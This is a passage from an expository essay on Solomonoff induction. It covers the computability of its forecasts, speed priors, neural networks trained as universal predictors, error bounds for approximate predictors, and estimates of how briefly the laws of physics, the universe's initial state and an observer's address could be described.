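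The mixture's probability for a string, ξ(x), is semicomputable, which means that a search through programs can give lower bounds that rise toward the true value. But a forecast is a ratio, ξ(x1) / ξ(x), and its estimate can rise or fall as the two bounds rise. Suppose, for illustration, that the programs found in the first hour give lower bounds of 0.010 for ξ(x) and 0.006 for ξ(x1). The estimated probability of a 1 is then 60 per cent. The next day, the search finds a slow program that prints x and then a 0, which raises the bound on ξ(x) to 0.030 and lowers the estimate to 20 per cent. A week later, a still slower program may raise the estimate again.

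Sterkenburg gives a short proof that the forecast is not even semicomputable. If it were, one could write 1s until the computed lower bound on the probability of another 1 rose above one half, which must happen eventually because the mixture converges on the sequence of endless 1s. One could then write a 0 and repeat the procedure forever. This would produce a computable sequence on which the forecasts were badly wrong infinitely often, which is impossible because the mixture converges on every computable sequence.

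The forecast is therefore only limit-computable. A decreasing sequence of upper bounds converging to the forecast would show how far off an estimate could be. But a number with converging upper and lower bounds is computable, and Putnam's argument rules out a computable forecast.

A forecaster has to stop the search at some point and use the current estimate. If a computable rule determines when to stop, the whole procedure is a computable predictor, and Putnam's argument applies to it. If no computable rule describes the forecaster's decisions, then, as Sterkenburg points out, the mixture is not within a computer's reach.

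### Neth's dilemma

Two standard objections to Solomonoff induction are that it depends on the choice of reference machine and that nobody can compute it. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) argues that the usual replies to these objections conflict.

The reply to machine dependence is that forecasters with universal priors on different machines almost surely come to agree as they see more data. This follows from a theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins, because these priors give zero probability to the same events. The reply to uncomputability is to use computable approximations, but these can lose the guarantee of agreement. By Putnam's argument, each approximation gives probability zero to some computable sequence, and if another gives that sequence a positive probability, the theorem doesn't apply to them.

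Suppose one forecaster considers only a fair coin, while another divides the prior equally between a fair coin and endless 0s. If the data are all 0s, the first always gives the next 0 a probability of one half, while the second gives it more than 99.9 per cent after ten 0s. From the start, the second forecaster should have seen a probability of one half that they would end up in complete disagreement about whether the 0s continue forever. Neth cites a general theorem by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart that such disagreement can happen whenever one forecaster gives a positive probability to something the other rules out.

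The two approximations may come from different reference machines, or from different ways of cutting the search short on the same machine. So even if everyone agreed on the most natural machine, the choice of approximation could make a permanent difference.

Approximations that rule out the same events would all exclude some computable sequences in advance, so accepting only these would require the kind of assumption a universal prior is intended to avoid. Neth doubts that a forecaster can instead hold the universal prior and use approximations only as tools for calculation, because a physical agent can presumably represent and act on only a computable prior.

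This result is limited, because if both approximations are mixtures that give the true environment a positive weight, both converge to its probabilities and therefore to each other. The regret bound also still holds for that environment. However, the forecaster loses the guarantee that every computable environment has some weight. Neth adds that none of this should trouble people who already think a prior expresses personal assumptions.

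### Charging for running time

The universal prior takes no account of how long a program runs. Schmidhuber (2002), in *The Speed Prior*, objected that it therefore gives high probability to some data that are extremely hard to compute, and proposed a prior that penalises slow programs. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, proved the first general loss bounds for this approach. They also introduced a variant with a simpler formula:

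S(x) = Σ 2^(−length(p)) / t(p, x)

The sum covers all programs p that print a string starting with x, and t(p, x) is the number of steps p needs to print x. Doubling a program's running time therefore has the same effect on its weight as adding one bit to its length. A 100-bit program that runs for a million steps gets about the same weight as a 120-bit program would get if running time were not penalized.

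The proof of the basic bound still works. Keeping only the true program's term bounds the log loss on a deterministic sequence by the program's length plus log₂ t. The table shows this bound for a 100-bit program, ignoring constants. The universal mixture's bound would be 100 bits in every case.

| Steps needed to print n bits | Limit for n = 1,000 | Limit for n = 1 million |
|---|---|---|
| n | 110 bits | 120 bits |
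| n² | 120 bits | 140 bits |
| n³ | 130 bits | 160 bits |
| 2^n | 1,100 bits (vacuous) | 1,000,100 bits (vacuous) |

If the running time is polynomial (at most a fixed power of n), the bound on total loss grows only with the logarithm of n, so the average loss per step still tends to zero. If each additional bit doubles the running time, the bound remains vacuous no matter how much data the forecaster collects.

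Filan and colleagues extended the result to random environments whose probabilities a polynomial-time program can estimate to within a constant factor. The KL divergence then also grows at most logarithmically. In a noisy environment, the bound on extra wrong guesses is roughly proportional to √(n log n), compared with √n for the universal mixture.

For Schmidhuber's original prior, they proved a logarithmic bound only for deterministic sequences. That prior weights a program roughly by 2^(−2 · length) / t, and counting the length twice doubles the penalty for describing random outcomes. For a fair coin, their method only bounds the regret at about 1 bit per toss, which guarantees nothing. They suspect that no logarithmic bound holds for random environments.

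Both speed priors are computable, but neither is computable in polynomial time. The proof uses Putnam's construction again. If a polynomial-time program could calculate a speed prior's forecasts accurately, another could generate a sequence on which those forecasts are wrong at every step. This would contradict the prior's loss bound, which allows only logarithmically many errors on that sequence. Filan and colleagues remark that each of these predictors, like Solomonoff's, succeeds on a certain class of sequences but cannot itself belong to that class.

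"Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors" gives an algorithm that, in general, takes exponential time for Schmidhuber's prior and doubly exponential time for the variant with better loss bounds. If a polynomial-time program generates the data, the algorithm takes only polynomial time for Schmidhuber's prior, but with a factor that grows exponentially with the program's length. Suppose a program prints 1,000 bits in 1,000 steps, and we want the prior's probability for those bits to within 1 per cent. Leaving out constants, the paper's formulas give about 10 trillion steps for a 10-bit program, or nearly three hours at a billion steps per second. For a 20-bit program, they give about 500 years at the same speed.

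Filan and colleagues describe a method, published by Vladimir Vovk in 1989, that runs in polynomial time and learns every environment within set limits on running time and description length. But the forecaster has to choose those limits before seeing the data, and the method guarantees nothing about environments even slightly beyond them.

### Training networks on random programs

Nobody can calculate the mixture's probabilities, but we can easily sample from it by feeding random bits to a universal machine. A predictor that minimises average log loss on such samples would reproduce the mixture's forecasts. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks this way.

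The sampling needs limits because some programs run forever. The team generated random programs in BrainPhoque, a seven-instruction variant of the language Brainfuck in which every program is valid. They ran each program for up to 1,000 steps with 200 memory cells, and kept at most 256 output symbols from an alphabet of 17. They proved that an ideal learner with unlimited samples would converge to a version of the universal mixture with the same limits, and to the full mixture as the limits grew.

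They trained five types of network, each in three sizes. These included transformers, the architecture behind large language models, and LSTMs, an older design that reads symbols one by one and keeps a running memory. For comparison, they also trained networks on 15 algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings, and on random sources where each symbol depends on a varying number of earlier ones. The best possible predictor for these sources is known and computable, and the largest transformers and LSTMs matched it.

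Larger networks did better on the output of random programs, and all the networks had a lower log loss than an upper bound on the universal predictor's loss. The team calculated this bound from the program behind each sequence, after removing redundant instructions. They call the bound loose, and nobody can calculate the universal predictor's actual loss, so the comparison doesn't show how close the networks came to it. The networks' regret rose with the length of the program that generated the data.

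The networks transferred some of what they had learned. Transformers trained only on random programs became slightly more accurate on the algorithmic tasks, and LSTMs transferred best to the random sources. The transformers did badly on sequences of 1,024 symbols, four times as long as those in training, while the LSTMs did better. Grau-Moya and colleagues say they cannot guarantee that their networks are universal.

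Training used 500,000 batches of 128 sequences, or 64 million sequences (about 2^26). A particular 100-bit program has a probability of 2^(−100), so it would turn up about once in 2^74 such training runs. A network can predict such a program's output well only by generalising from other programs, and the theory of universal priors does not explain how networks do this.

A universal prior does not require fair coin tosses, so the team could favour some programs when sampling. Their sampling method produced 137 times as many "interesting" programs. They would like to favour programs relevant to human tasks, because random programs rarely resemble those tasks.

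Several papers have developed the idea further. *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (2025) starts from a different kind of universal machine, which first samples a program and then an output. Solomonoff induction predicts a single sequence, but a language model learns from many separate texts. Joining the texts end to end could introduce false clues, such as their order, so *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) instead puts a prior over universal machines and updates it on each text. The result is again a universal mixture. Its average excess error per text tends to zero as the collection grows, but the mixture is no more computable than the original.

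People disagree about whether ordinary language models already approximate Solomonoff induction. Grau-Moya and colleagues suggest that the models' ability to learn from examples in a prompt may be a sign of rough approximation. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) supports this view, while *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) rejects it. Sterkenburg points out that any computable method counts as an approximation, given a suitable choice of reference machine and limits. A useful claim needs a measure of how close the approximation is and a theorem about what that closeness guarantees.

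### A small average gap and a very large error

Li and Teng prove such a theorem. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (2026), a follow-up by Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues to their earlier work, left open what happens when training does not reach the ideal predictor, and Li and Teng took up that question.

Let ρ be the trained predictor and η its expected extra log loss, in bits, on sequences drawn from the mixture. In symbols, D(ξ‖ρ) ≤ η. If training uses such sequences, η is also the amount by which the average training loss could still fall with unlimited data. Li and Teng proved that in every environment μ covered by the mixture, up to constants,

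expected total squared error of ρ ≤ 1.1 · ( K(μ) + η · 2^K(μ) )

The exact mixture's bound contains only the first term. The second term appears because η is the gap averaged over all environments. Sequences from μ may make up only about 2^(−K(μ)) of the mixture's probability, so the gap on those sequences can be about η · 2^K(μ) even when the average is η.

To show that this can happen, Li and Teng start with a deterministic environment μ and an opening string y that μ always produces but that has very low probability under the mixture. They then build ρ, which matches the mixture's forecasts everywhere, except that after y it gives each bit a probability of one half for the next N steps of μ's sequence.

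Suppose the mixture gives y a probability of one in a million, and N is 1,000. If the mixture generates the data, each altered forecast matters in at most one in a million sequences, where it adds at most 1 bit of expected loss. The 1,000 alterations therefore add at most 0.001 bits of loss on average. But if μ generates the data, y is certain to occur, and each altered forecast has a squared error of 0.5, for a total of 500.

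If the mixture gives y a probability q, one can alter about η/q forecasts without exceeding η. The damage is greatest when q is as small as the weight of μ. Li and Teng find such environments by letting y consist of m ones, a zero and m patternless bits, followed by zeros forever. The number of ones gives the length of the patternless part, so a program for μ needs hardly anything beyond a program for y, and q is about 2^(−K(μ)). Such an environment exists for every m, so the bound is tight up to a constant factor for infinitely many environments.

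If K(μ) = 100, the exact mixture's total squared error is at most about 69. For the approximation, with η = 2^(−20), about a millionth of a bit over an entire sequence, η · 2^K(μ) is 2^80, or about 1.2 × 10^24. If q is exactly 2^(−100), the construction makes ρ guess blindly for 2^80 steps, which would take 38 million years at a billion forecasts per second.

With this value of η, the second term is smaller than the first only for environments of up to 24 bits, or three characters of text. For a 100-bit environment, η would have to be below 2^(−100) to keep the second term below 1. Each additional bit of complexity requires a predictor twice as accurate.

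The theorem doesn't imply that trained networks behave like this. The predictor in the proof is artificial, and a real network may extend what it has learned to environments it has never seen. But a low average loss can't show that it does, because a predictor with the same average loss could be useless in a rare environment.

### Typical environments and rare ones

Li and Teng proved, however, that if the environment is itself drawn at random from the prior, replacing ξ with ρ adds at most η · ln 2 to the expected total squared error. For η = 2^(−20), that is less than a millionth.

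The proof uses the fact that, after any history, the mixture's forecast is the weighted mean of the environments' forecasts. The weighted mean squared distance from these forecasts to any number equals their variance plus the squared distance from that number to their mean. Using an approximation instead of the mixture therefore increases the mean squared distance by exactly the squared distance between the approximation's forecast and the mixture's.

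The two results are consistent. In the 100-bit example, the total squared error is about 2^79, but the environment has a weight of only 2^(−100), so it contributes about 2^(−21) to the average. A benchmark that samples tasks the same way as the training data would almost never include this environment.

Li and Teng also cover cases between these extremes, where the test environments come from a different distribution. If no environment is more than C times as likely in the test as in training, the extra error is at most

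ln 2 · ( √(log₂ C) + √(C · η) )²

This is the average excess over a mixture designed for the test distribution. If the test samples only from one family of environments, in proportion to their training weights, C is 1 divided by the family's share of the training distribution. The table gives the limit for η = 2^(−20).

| Family's share of training | Limit on extra total squared error |
|---|---|
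| Everything | 0.0000007 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 7 |
| 1 in a million | 21 |
| 1 in a billion | 916 |
| 1 in 2^100 | 8 × 10^23 |

For environments built from a short template and many arbitrary bits, the combined weight of the whole family gives a bound on the average extra error. A source that repeats a particular block of 1,000 patternless bits has a weight of around 2^(−1000), so its worst-case bound is astronomically large. But all such sources together might have a weight of one in a billion. The extra error, averaged over the possible blocks, is then at most 916, which is of the same order as the exact mixture's limit of about 693. A forecaster can therefore expect reasonable results on a typical block, but has no useful guarantee for any particular one.

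If an important family is too rare, one can train on it more often. Giving it 1 per cent of the training data, with the same η, reduces the limit to about 5, however rare the family was before. Li and Teng use this to explain why adding synthetic data can help, and why developers often mix in some of the old training data when they fine-tune a model on new tasks. Giving the new tasks a larger share improves the guarantee for them but weakens it for the old tasks. Both methods require knowing beforehand which rare environments will matter.

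Li and Teng also propose a training objective that needs no such knowledge. It is the average of the p-th power of the log loss, which penalises large losses on rare sequences more heavily than the average log loss does. The second term in the error bound becomes roughly the p-th root of η · 2^K(μ), where η is now the gap in the new objective, and the bound gains a term that grows with log n. With p = 2, a value of 2^80 would become 2^40, which is still about a trillion.

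A learner with limited training data may also give probability zero to something it never saw in training, and its log loss is infinite if that later occurs. Li and Teng therefore switch to squared error, for which the expected effect of limited data shrinks exponentially with the number of training sequences. But the rate in their proof depends on the square of the probability of the rarest sequence. For strings of 256 bits, that probability is at most 2^(−256), so this part of the guarantee becomes useful only after more than 2^500 training sequences.

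Approximation also makes the choice of reference machine matter more. If the complexities on two machines differ by at most c bits, switching machines increases the exact mixture's loss by only about c bits. But when a predictor is trained with one machine's prior and tested on environments drawn from the other's, the upper bound on its extra error contains the term 4^c · η. With η = 2^(−20), this term is 1 when the machines differ by 10 bits and about a million when they differ by 20. Tromp's bound of 617 bits for translating between two very small languages is far too large for this guarantee to be useful.

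## How short a description the laws and initial state of the universe may have

If a short program can generate the true environment, the error bound becomes useful after little data, however messy the observations look. The known laws of physics fit on a page or two, and the universe may have begun in a simple state, so the shortest program for the universe as a whole might be short. Several people have guessed its length, but nobody has written such a program.

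### Estimates for the laws

The lowest well-known figure is 500 bits. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, gave it in *Complexity and Intelligence* as the length of a program that simulates all of space and time and every branch of the quantum state. He offered no calculation, and allowed that the real figure is however many bits the correct equations take.

The constants of nature alone would probably take more than that. Physicists can remove some constants by choosing suitable units. If they measure distance in light-seconds, for example, the speed of light is 1. By a common count, about 26 pure numbers remain, such as the strengths of forces and ratios of particle masses, and no accepted theory predicts them. Stating a number to six digits takes about 20 bits, and nine digits take about 30. The 26 constants therefore take about 520 to 780 bits, not counting the program's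 equations.

The number of digits worth including depends on the data. Physicists know the strength of electromagnetism to about ten digits but the mass of the up quark only to within a few per cent. By the rule used earlier for the sales model's parameters, learning 26 constants from a trillion observations takes about 26 · ½ · log₂ 10^12 bits, which is again about 520.

Hutter (2010), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, estimated the length of a complete program. He combined Einstein's theory of gravity with the Standard Model, which covers all the known particles and every force except gravity. By his count, the equations take one line, and adding the constants brings the total to about a page. Defining the symbols takes another page, and the underlying mathematics, down to the axioms of set theory, takes a third.

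Hutter guessed that these three pages of logic would grow to about ten pages, or 20,000 bytes, when written as a C program that simulates the universe. He conjectured that the shortest program on a universal Turing machine might be only a tenth as long. String theory would need about the same length, because its equations are more elegant but the description must also specify how its extra dimensions are folded up. He called all these numbers a quick rule-of-thumb guess.

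The table converts the estimates into bits and shows how much data the theorem would need to guarantee an average squared error below 0.01.

| Estimate | Length in bits | Data needed, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's figure | 500 | 35,000 |
| 26 constants alone | 520 to 780 | 36,000 to 54,000 |
| Hutter, shortest program | 16,000 | 1.1 million |
| Hutter, simple C program | 160,000 | 11 million |

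Even the largest amount in the last column is about 1.4 megabytes. But these guarantees apply to a forecaster who receives the complete record of the universe. An observer inside the universe sees a tiny part of that record and needs further information to pick that part out.

### Short programs for lattice physics

Physicists already simulate parts of the Standard Model, and the lengths of their programs offer a rough check on these guesses. They replace continuous space and time with a grid of points, called a lattice, so that a computer handles only finitely many variables. *Quantum Chromodynamics* (2016) reprints a short C program by Michael Creutz for a toy force field on a four-dimensional lattice, in which each link between neighbouring points has the value 1 or −1. In *QCDF90*, Dasgupta, Levi and colleagues needed only 28 lines for the step that updates the field of the strong force,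 which holds atomic nuclei together. *QCDLAB* limits what it calls a minimal test program to a few printed pages.

These programs are short partly because other software does much of the work. The 28 lines rely on a larger set of modules and simulate a version of the theory that ignores how quarks affect the force field. The first version of QCDLAB covers only a simplified theory with one dimension of space. A later version, described in *Lattice QCD with QCDLAB* (2018), covers the strong force but uses the mathematics package GNU Octave for the matrix calculations. Kolmogorov complexity counts everything the reference machine does not supply, so a fair count would include the parts of these libraries that the simulations use.

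Lattice programs also do less than simulate a universe, since they usually calculate averages, such as the mass of a particle, and not a sequence of events. They are evidence that the equations can be encoded compactly, but a program for the probabilities of actual observations would need more code.

The weak force, which causes some kinds of radioactive decay, makes it harder to describe the rest of the Standard Model in only a few more lines, because this force treats left-handed and right-handed particles differently. Nielsen and Ninomiya proved that, under mild assumptions, particles on a lattice come in left- and right-handed pairs. In *A gauge-invariant measure for lattice chiral fermions*, Craig (2026) wrote that physicists had therefore lacked a complete definition of the Standard Model from the start. Craig constructed a candidate lattice definition by comparing the particles' behaviour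 on finer and finer lattices.

In *A Note On Lattice Definition of Gauge Theories With Chiral Fermions*, Witten (2026) uses a more direct method. He puts only the force fields on the lattice, fills in their values smoothly between the points, and lets the particles move in continuous space. He shows that, for a finite volume and a fixed lattice spacing, a computer could in principle carry out the whole calculation. In practice, the usual random-sampling methods fail because the particles contribute factors that are not always positive and so cannot serve as probabilities.

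Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, so a simulation that is possible in principle is enough. Witten's method suggests that the weak force does not make the program enormously longer, although it adds much more than a few lines. So far, practical simulations have covered only much simpler theories of this kind. *Simulating a chiral gauge theory* (2026) reports the first simulation of a standard example in one spatial dimension that does not rely on the interaction being weak.

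### Why the estimates are only upper limits

The length of any working program is an upper limit on K. But K is uncomputable, so no general method can find its exact value. Most lower limits cannot be proved either. Gregory Chaitin proved that for each consistent formal system of mathematics, there is a number such that the system cannot prove any particular string's complexity exceeds it. So even if someone wrote Hutter's program in 20,000 bytes, there would probably be no way to prove that a much shorter one does not exist.

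Even the upper limits on the description length of physics are hypothetical, because no working program exists. Hutter notes that the combined axioms of the Standard Model and gravity are probably inconsistent and that it is unclear how to turn them into a simulation. A future unified theory could be shorter or longer than the current combination. The figures also depend on the reference machine.

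An undiscovered formula might generate all 26 constants from a few symbols, so even a total of 500 bits could be too high. But if the exact value of some constant has no finite description, K(μ) could be infinite. As with the coin's bias, rounding the constants would make predictions only slightly worse, and stating all 26 to a hundred digits each takes only about 8,600 bits.

### Tegmark's argument for a simple universe

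The laws do not determine how the universe began, and the initial state could need a far longer description than the laws. The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms, so a list with one bit per atom would make Hutter's 160,000 bits negligible. Tegmark (1996) argued in *Does the Universe in Fact Contain Almost No Information?* that no such list is necessary.

He starts by assuming that the quantum state of the universe shortly after the big bang was simple, perhaps like a vacuum. A program that defines a theory of fields also defines that theory's vacuum, so this initial state adds very little to the program's length. Cosmologists describe the early variations in density in a similar way. They usually assume that the statistics of these variations were the same everywhere and in every direction, so a single function of distance is enough to describe them.

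Even a uniform quantum state contains small variations, because Heisenberg's uncertainty principle prevents the density from staying exactly even. The universe's early state is therefore a superposition, or combination, of many slightly different arrangements of matter.

Gravity then amplifies these differences, because a slightly denser region attracts more matter and becomes denser still. This process is chaotic, so arrangements that began almost alike end up with completely different stars and planets. The superposition of tiny differences becomes a superposition of very different worlds, including one where Earth forms where it did and another where it forms a metre further north.

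Tegmark also assumes that quantum states never collapse, meaning that the Schrödinger equation always holds and no random event singles out one of these worlds. A program can therefore calculate the whole state, which includes all of them, from the initial state and the laws. Observers see only one world because light and other particles constantly bounce off large objects, which prevents anyone from noticing the superposition. This effect is called decoherence. Tegmark notes that the faint microwave radiation left over from the big bang is enough to give a bowling ball a definite position to within a small fraction of an atom's radius.

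His example is an experimenter, Angélica, who measures the spins of n silver atoms and writes 1 for "up" and 0 for "down". Afterwards, the quantum state contains a version of her for each of the 2^n possible records. A short program describes all the versions together, but a typical version's record takes about n bits to describe. Similarly, a short program can print every possible thousand-page book, although most of those books have no short description.

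A program that outputs the universe's state at a particular moment also has to specify the time. Even in units of 10^(−43) seconds, the present age of the universe takes only about 200 bits to write down.

Tegmark argues that chaos does not rule out the calculation, because the Schrödinger equation is linear and the complete quantum state therefore does not evolve chaotically. Even in a chaotic system, where small rounding errors grow quickly, one can offset the errors by starting with more digits. This makes the program slower but hardly longer, provided that some program can supply as many digits of the initial state as the calculation needs.

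The weakest step in Tegmark's argument is his assumption that the initial state was simple. He suggests that galaxy surveys and measurements of the microwave background could provide evidence about that state. If it was complex, chaos and decoherence would still make each world look more complex than the whole, but the whole would no longer have a short description. Tegmark does not estimate how many bits a description of the whole would take.

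### Ćirković's objections

Ćirković (2001), in *Is the Universe Really So Simple?*, called Tegmark's proposal the low-information universe and argued that it is probably false. One of his objections is that only the apparent information that observers find in one branch matters to physics, not the algorithmic information in the complete quantum state. This is compatible with Tegmark's view, since Tegmark also says that a branch looks complex. The distinction matters a great deal for prediction, because all of a forecaster's data come from one branch, and a short program for all branches together does not specify which one.

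Ćirković also argues that Tegmark needs the branches to be completely separate, because connections between them could contain an enormous amount of information. He cites an experiment proposed by Rainer Plaga, in which an isolated ion would carry a signal from one branch to another, and a thought experiment by David Deutsch, in which an observer simulated on a quantum computer splits into two versions that later merge.

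This objection is weak because a program that calculates the whole state also calculates any connections between its branches. The connections therefore add nothing to the program's length. If either experiment worked, it would support Tegmark's assumption that the other branches exist.

His next objection concerns black holes. Stephen Hawking showed that they slowly evaporate, and he proposed that information about whatever fell in is lost for good, an idea he gave up in 2004. Ćirković considers any such loss incompatible with Tegmark's proposal. It would violate the Schrödinger equation, but it need not lengthen the description much. If a fixed rule erases part of a state, a program can calculate the earlier state and then apply the rule, so the program grows only by the length of the rule. Ćirković allows that the information in the whole could stay almost constant under a different equation,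 as long as that equation is deterministic.

Another complaint is that Tegmark's proposal is extremely reductionist, since every song and painting would already have been implicit in the early variations in density. Ćirković admits that one cannot yet refute this on purely physical grounds. He adds that such works would be present only in the way that any book is present in a library of all possible books.

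The possibility of collapse is a more serious problem for Tegmark. In some theories, such as Ghirardi, Rimini and Weber's, quantum states really jump at random to one outcome. Tegmark accepts that his argument fails if such a theory is true, because each spin measurement would then add one bit to the description of the state.

But random collapse would hardly change the bound for Solomonoff induction. As with the fair coin, a short program can specify the law of random collapse, and the random outcomes do not add to the regret. The simplicity of the laws and the initial state therefore matters much more for prediction than whether collapse is real.

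### Whether a program can compute physics at all

All these estimates assume that the laws of physics are computable. The usual basis for this assumption is the physical Church–Turing thesis, that no physical device can compute more than a Turing machine can. Ord (2024), in *Bounds on the rates of growth and convergence of all physical processes*, describes it as the default hypothesis in physics and computer science but points out that it is unproven. It is also an empirical claim, since its truth depends on what the laws of physics are.

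*What does it mean for a system to compute?* (2025) distinguishes three versions of the physical Church-Turing thesis and reports that nobody knows whether any of them is correct. The most modest version is that physical computers can compute only Turing-computable functions. The second is that a Turing machine can simulate every physical system, and the boldest is that every physical property of every system is computable. Solomonoff's theorem requires something close to the second version, because a program has to calculate the probability of each next observation.

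The difference matters in a recent dispute. Faizal, Krauss and colleagues argue in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything* (2025) that no algorithm can capture all of physics and that the universe therefore cannot be a simulation. They start from Gödel's theorem, which says that a consistent formal theory able to express arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. They also list questions in physics that no algorithm can answer in general, such as whether a many-particle system will settle into thermal equilibrium.

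In *Provability vs. Execution*, Redden (2025) replies that this confuses proving facts about a process with running it. His example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few fixed rules. No algorithm can determine for every starting pattern whether it will eventually settle down, yet a simple program can always calculate the next step.

Redden is right that the conclusion does not follow. The undecidable questions count against the claim that every physical property is computable, but not against the simulation version. Faizal and colleagues also misstate Chaitin's theorem. They take it to mean that a theory cannot decide any sufficiently complex statement, but the statement that a very long random number equals itself is complex and easy to prove.

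Redden's reply does not show that physics is computable. He says that, "due to the Church-Turing thesis", nobody has shown that a machine more powerful than a Turing machine is physically possible, but that thesis is the point in dispute.

A better argument for computability starts from physical principles. Robin Gandy derived the physical Church-Turing thesis from three assumptions: the laws are the same everywhere and at all times, information travels at a limited speed, and a finite region holds a limited amount of information. *The physical Church-Turing thesis and the principles of quantum theory* (Arrighi and Dowek, 2011) extends his theorem to quantum theory.

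The limit on information is hard to justify because, as *The principle of a finite density of information* (2023) points out, even a quantum system with finitely many basic states could hold infinite information in the digits of a single number. The theorem therefore also needs a restriction on which numbers can occur in quantum states, and the right restriction is an open question.

Quantum theory in its standard form permits some operations that would compute uncomputable functions if anyone could carry them out. Michael Nielsen inferred that either the Church–Turing thesis needs revision or nature does not allow all these operations. *Quantum Information Theory and the Foundations of Quantum Mechanics* objects to using the thesis to rule out such operations. The evidence for the original thesis concerns which functions people can calculate by following rules, so it does not show what physical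 systems can do.

General relativity raises a similar possibility, because it allows spacetimes in which a computer could run forever while a distant observer receives its answer within a finite time. The computer could search for a contradiction in set theory and send a signal if it found one, so silence would mean that there is none. No one has built such a device, but Wüthrich (2014), in *A quantum-information-theoretic complement to a general-relativistic implementation of a beyond-Turing computer*, discusses a concrete design by István Németi and Gyula Dávid and suggests that whether it could work may depend on quantum gravity.

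Witten's result is evidence for computability because it gives an algorithm for theories such as the Standard Model on a lattice of any fixed spacing. It doesn't cover gravity, and there is still no proof of what happens as the spacing shrinks to zero. Hsu (2026) describes a related construction in *The Standard Model on a finite bosonic lattice with continuum Weyl fermions* and says this limit remains open for the force and Higgs fields. If the predictions converge but nobody can calculate how fast, finer lattices give better estimates, but we can't tell how accurate they are. The exact predictions might then be only limit-computable, like the forecasts of the universal mixture.

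Observation alone may never show whether physics is computable, because no finite set of measurements can rule out a computable source. Any finite record has a program that prints it, if only by storing every bit. Even if the true laws are uncomputable, the mixture can predict well when some short program approximates the probabilities of what the forecaster observes.

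## What an observer must know beyond the laws

Every forecaster observes only part of the universe, such as the readings of one instrument, the accounts of one firm or what one person sees. People disagree about whether the length of a program for the whole universe matters in that case. Some consider it irrelevant because Solomonoff induction predicts a particular stream of observations and not the universe. Others reply that one can describe any such stream by describing the universe and then saying where in it to look, so a simple universe limits the complexity of everything in it.

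Both sides are partly right. The K(μ) in the error bound belongs to the environment that produces the forecaster's own data, and a program for the universe gives an upper limit on it:

K(μ) ≤ length of the universe program + length of the observer program + a constant

The observer program picks out one observer's data from the universe program's output, so it has to contain the observer's address. Supplying this address is called observer localisation. A short universe program helps the forecaster only if the address is short too.

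### 111 bits to find one person

Hutter's complete theory of everything is a pair of programs. The universe program prints the whole history of the universe, coded like a very detailed three-dimensional film, and the observer program prints what one observer perceives of it. Among the pairs that reproduce the observer's data so far, Hutter selects the one with the smallest total length and uses it to forecast.

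To estimate the length of an address, he sorts all the stars by the date they formed, which the universe program supplies. He assumes about 10^22 stars today and multiplies by three to include earlier generations. He then numbers the planets and the people in the same way.

| What the address picks out | Number of candidates | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| The Sun among all stars that have ever existed | 3 × 10^22 | 75 |
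| The Earth among the Sun's planets | 8 | 3 |
| One person among all living people | 7 billion | 33 |
| Total | | 111 |

These 111 bits add about 7,700 bits, just under a kilobyte, to the data required before the theorem guarantees an average squared error below 0.01.

Coordinates would also work, and Hutter expects them to take more bits but still very few. Giving a position in the observable universe to the nearest metre and a time to the nearest second takes about 330 bits. The finest units that physicists consider meaningful are the Planck length and the Planck time. *The Observer World* (2026), a paper on cryptography, calculates that 203 bits are enough to number every Planck time since the big bang. Adding three spatial coordinates in Planck lengths brings the total to about 820 bits.

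The count of 111 bits leaves out the definitions a program needs to find an observer. A program that numbers the stars must first identify a star in a raw list of particles and fields, then a planet, then a person. It must also turn that person's physical state into a sequence of observations. Hutter simplifies this last step by using a video camera as the observer, and he does not estimate how many bits any of these definitions need. They could easily take thousands, although the number would not grow with the size of the universe.

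Addresses are so short that a theory can place its observers somewhere unremarkable without becoming much longer. A Sun-centred theory needs 3 bits to specify which of eight planets is the Earth, plus a routine that converts positions seen from the Sun into positions seen from the Earth. If it fits the astronomical tables as well as an Earth-centred theory does, it is better whenever its laws are shorter by more than the length of these additions.

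### An address as long as the data

The address is not always short. Hutter's extreme case is a catalogue that lists the binary numbers one after another:

1 10 11 100 101 110 111 1000 …

A very short program can print an endless sequence that contains every finite string, including a complete coded record of our universe. If theories were ranked only by the length of the program that generates the universe, this sequence would rank above every theory in physics.

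But nobody can use the catalogue to predict anything without knowing where in it to look. Suppose the record of the universe is a string of a million bits that starts with 1. That string is one of the numbers in the catalogue, and the only general way to specify which one is to state all million bits. Searching for the data already observed doesn't help, because they occur in many places, followed by every possible continuation.

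Hutter's rule rejects the catalogue because it adds the two lengths together. A program that runs every possible program in turn scores much better under this rule. It also produces our universe, if our universe is computable, and the address is then the ordinary program for our universe. The total is only a constant number of bits longer than for ordinary physics, so this theory predicts nearly as well, but we still have to find the laws.

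A part can be far more complex than the whole. Arbital's *Algorithmic complexity*, an entry in an online reference work, gives the example of the Mandelbrot set, an endlessly detailed picture generated by a very simple rule. A program that draws only one small region needs both the rule and the region's exact location. Likewise, a program that prints every possible book is much shorter than one that prints only *Romeo and Juliet*.

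A reader objected that the shortest program for *Romeo and Juliet* need not find the play in a library of all books. The reader is right, so a book's address in the library gives only an upper limit on the length of its shortest program. For example, a book that contains only the letter *a* has a short program that doesn't use the library. But Arbital's comparison depends only on the play having no program as short as the library's, which is almost certain because there are so few short programs.

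An observer's data can have a much shorter description than the laws of physics plus the observer's address, as when a camera faces a blank wall. For richer data, the laws plus the address may be the shortest description known, and then the length of the address matters.

### One history among many

Hutter's 111 bits locate a person within a history that the universe program determines, and he explicitly excludes random events from the count. Quantum theory gives only probabilities for many events. If every outcome occurs in some branch, as Tegmark assumed, an observer's address must include the outcomes that distinguish their branch from the others. The 500 bits in *Complexity and Intelligence* do not include these outcomes.

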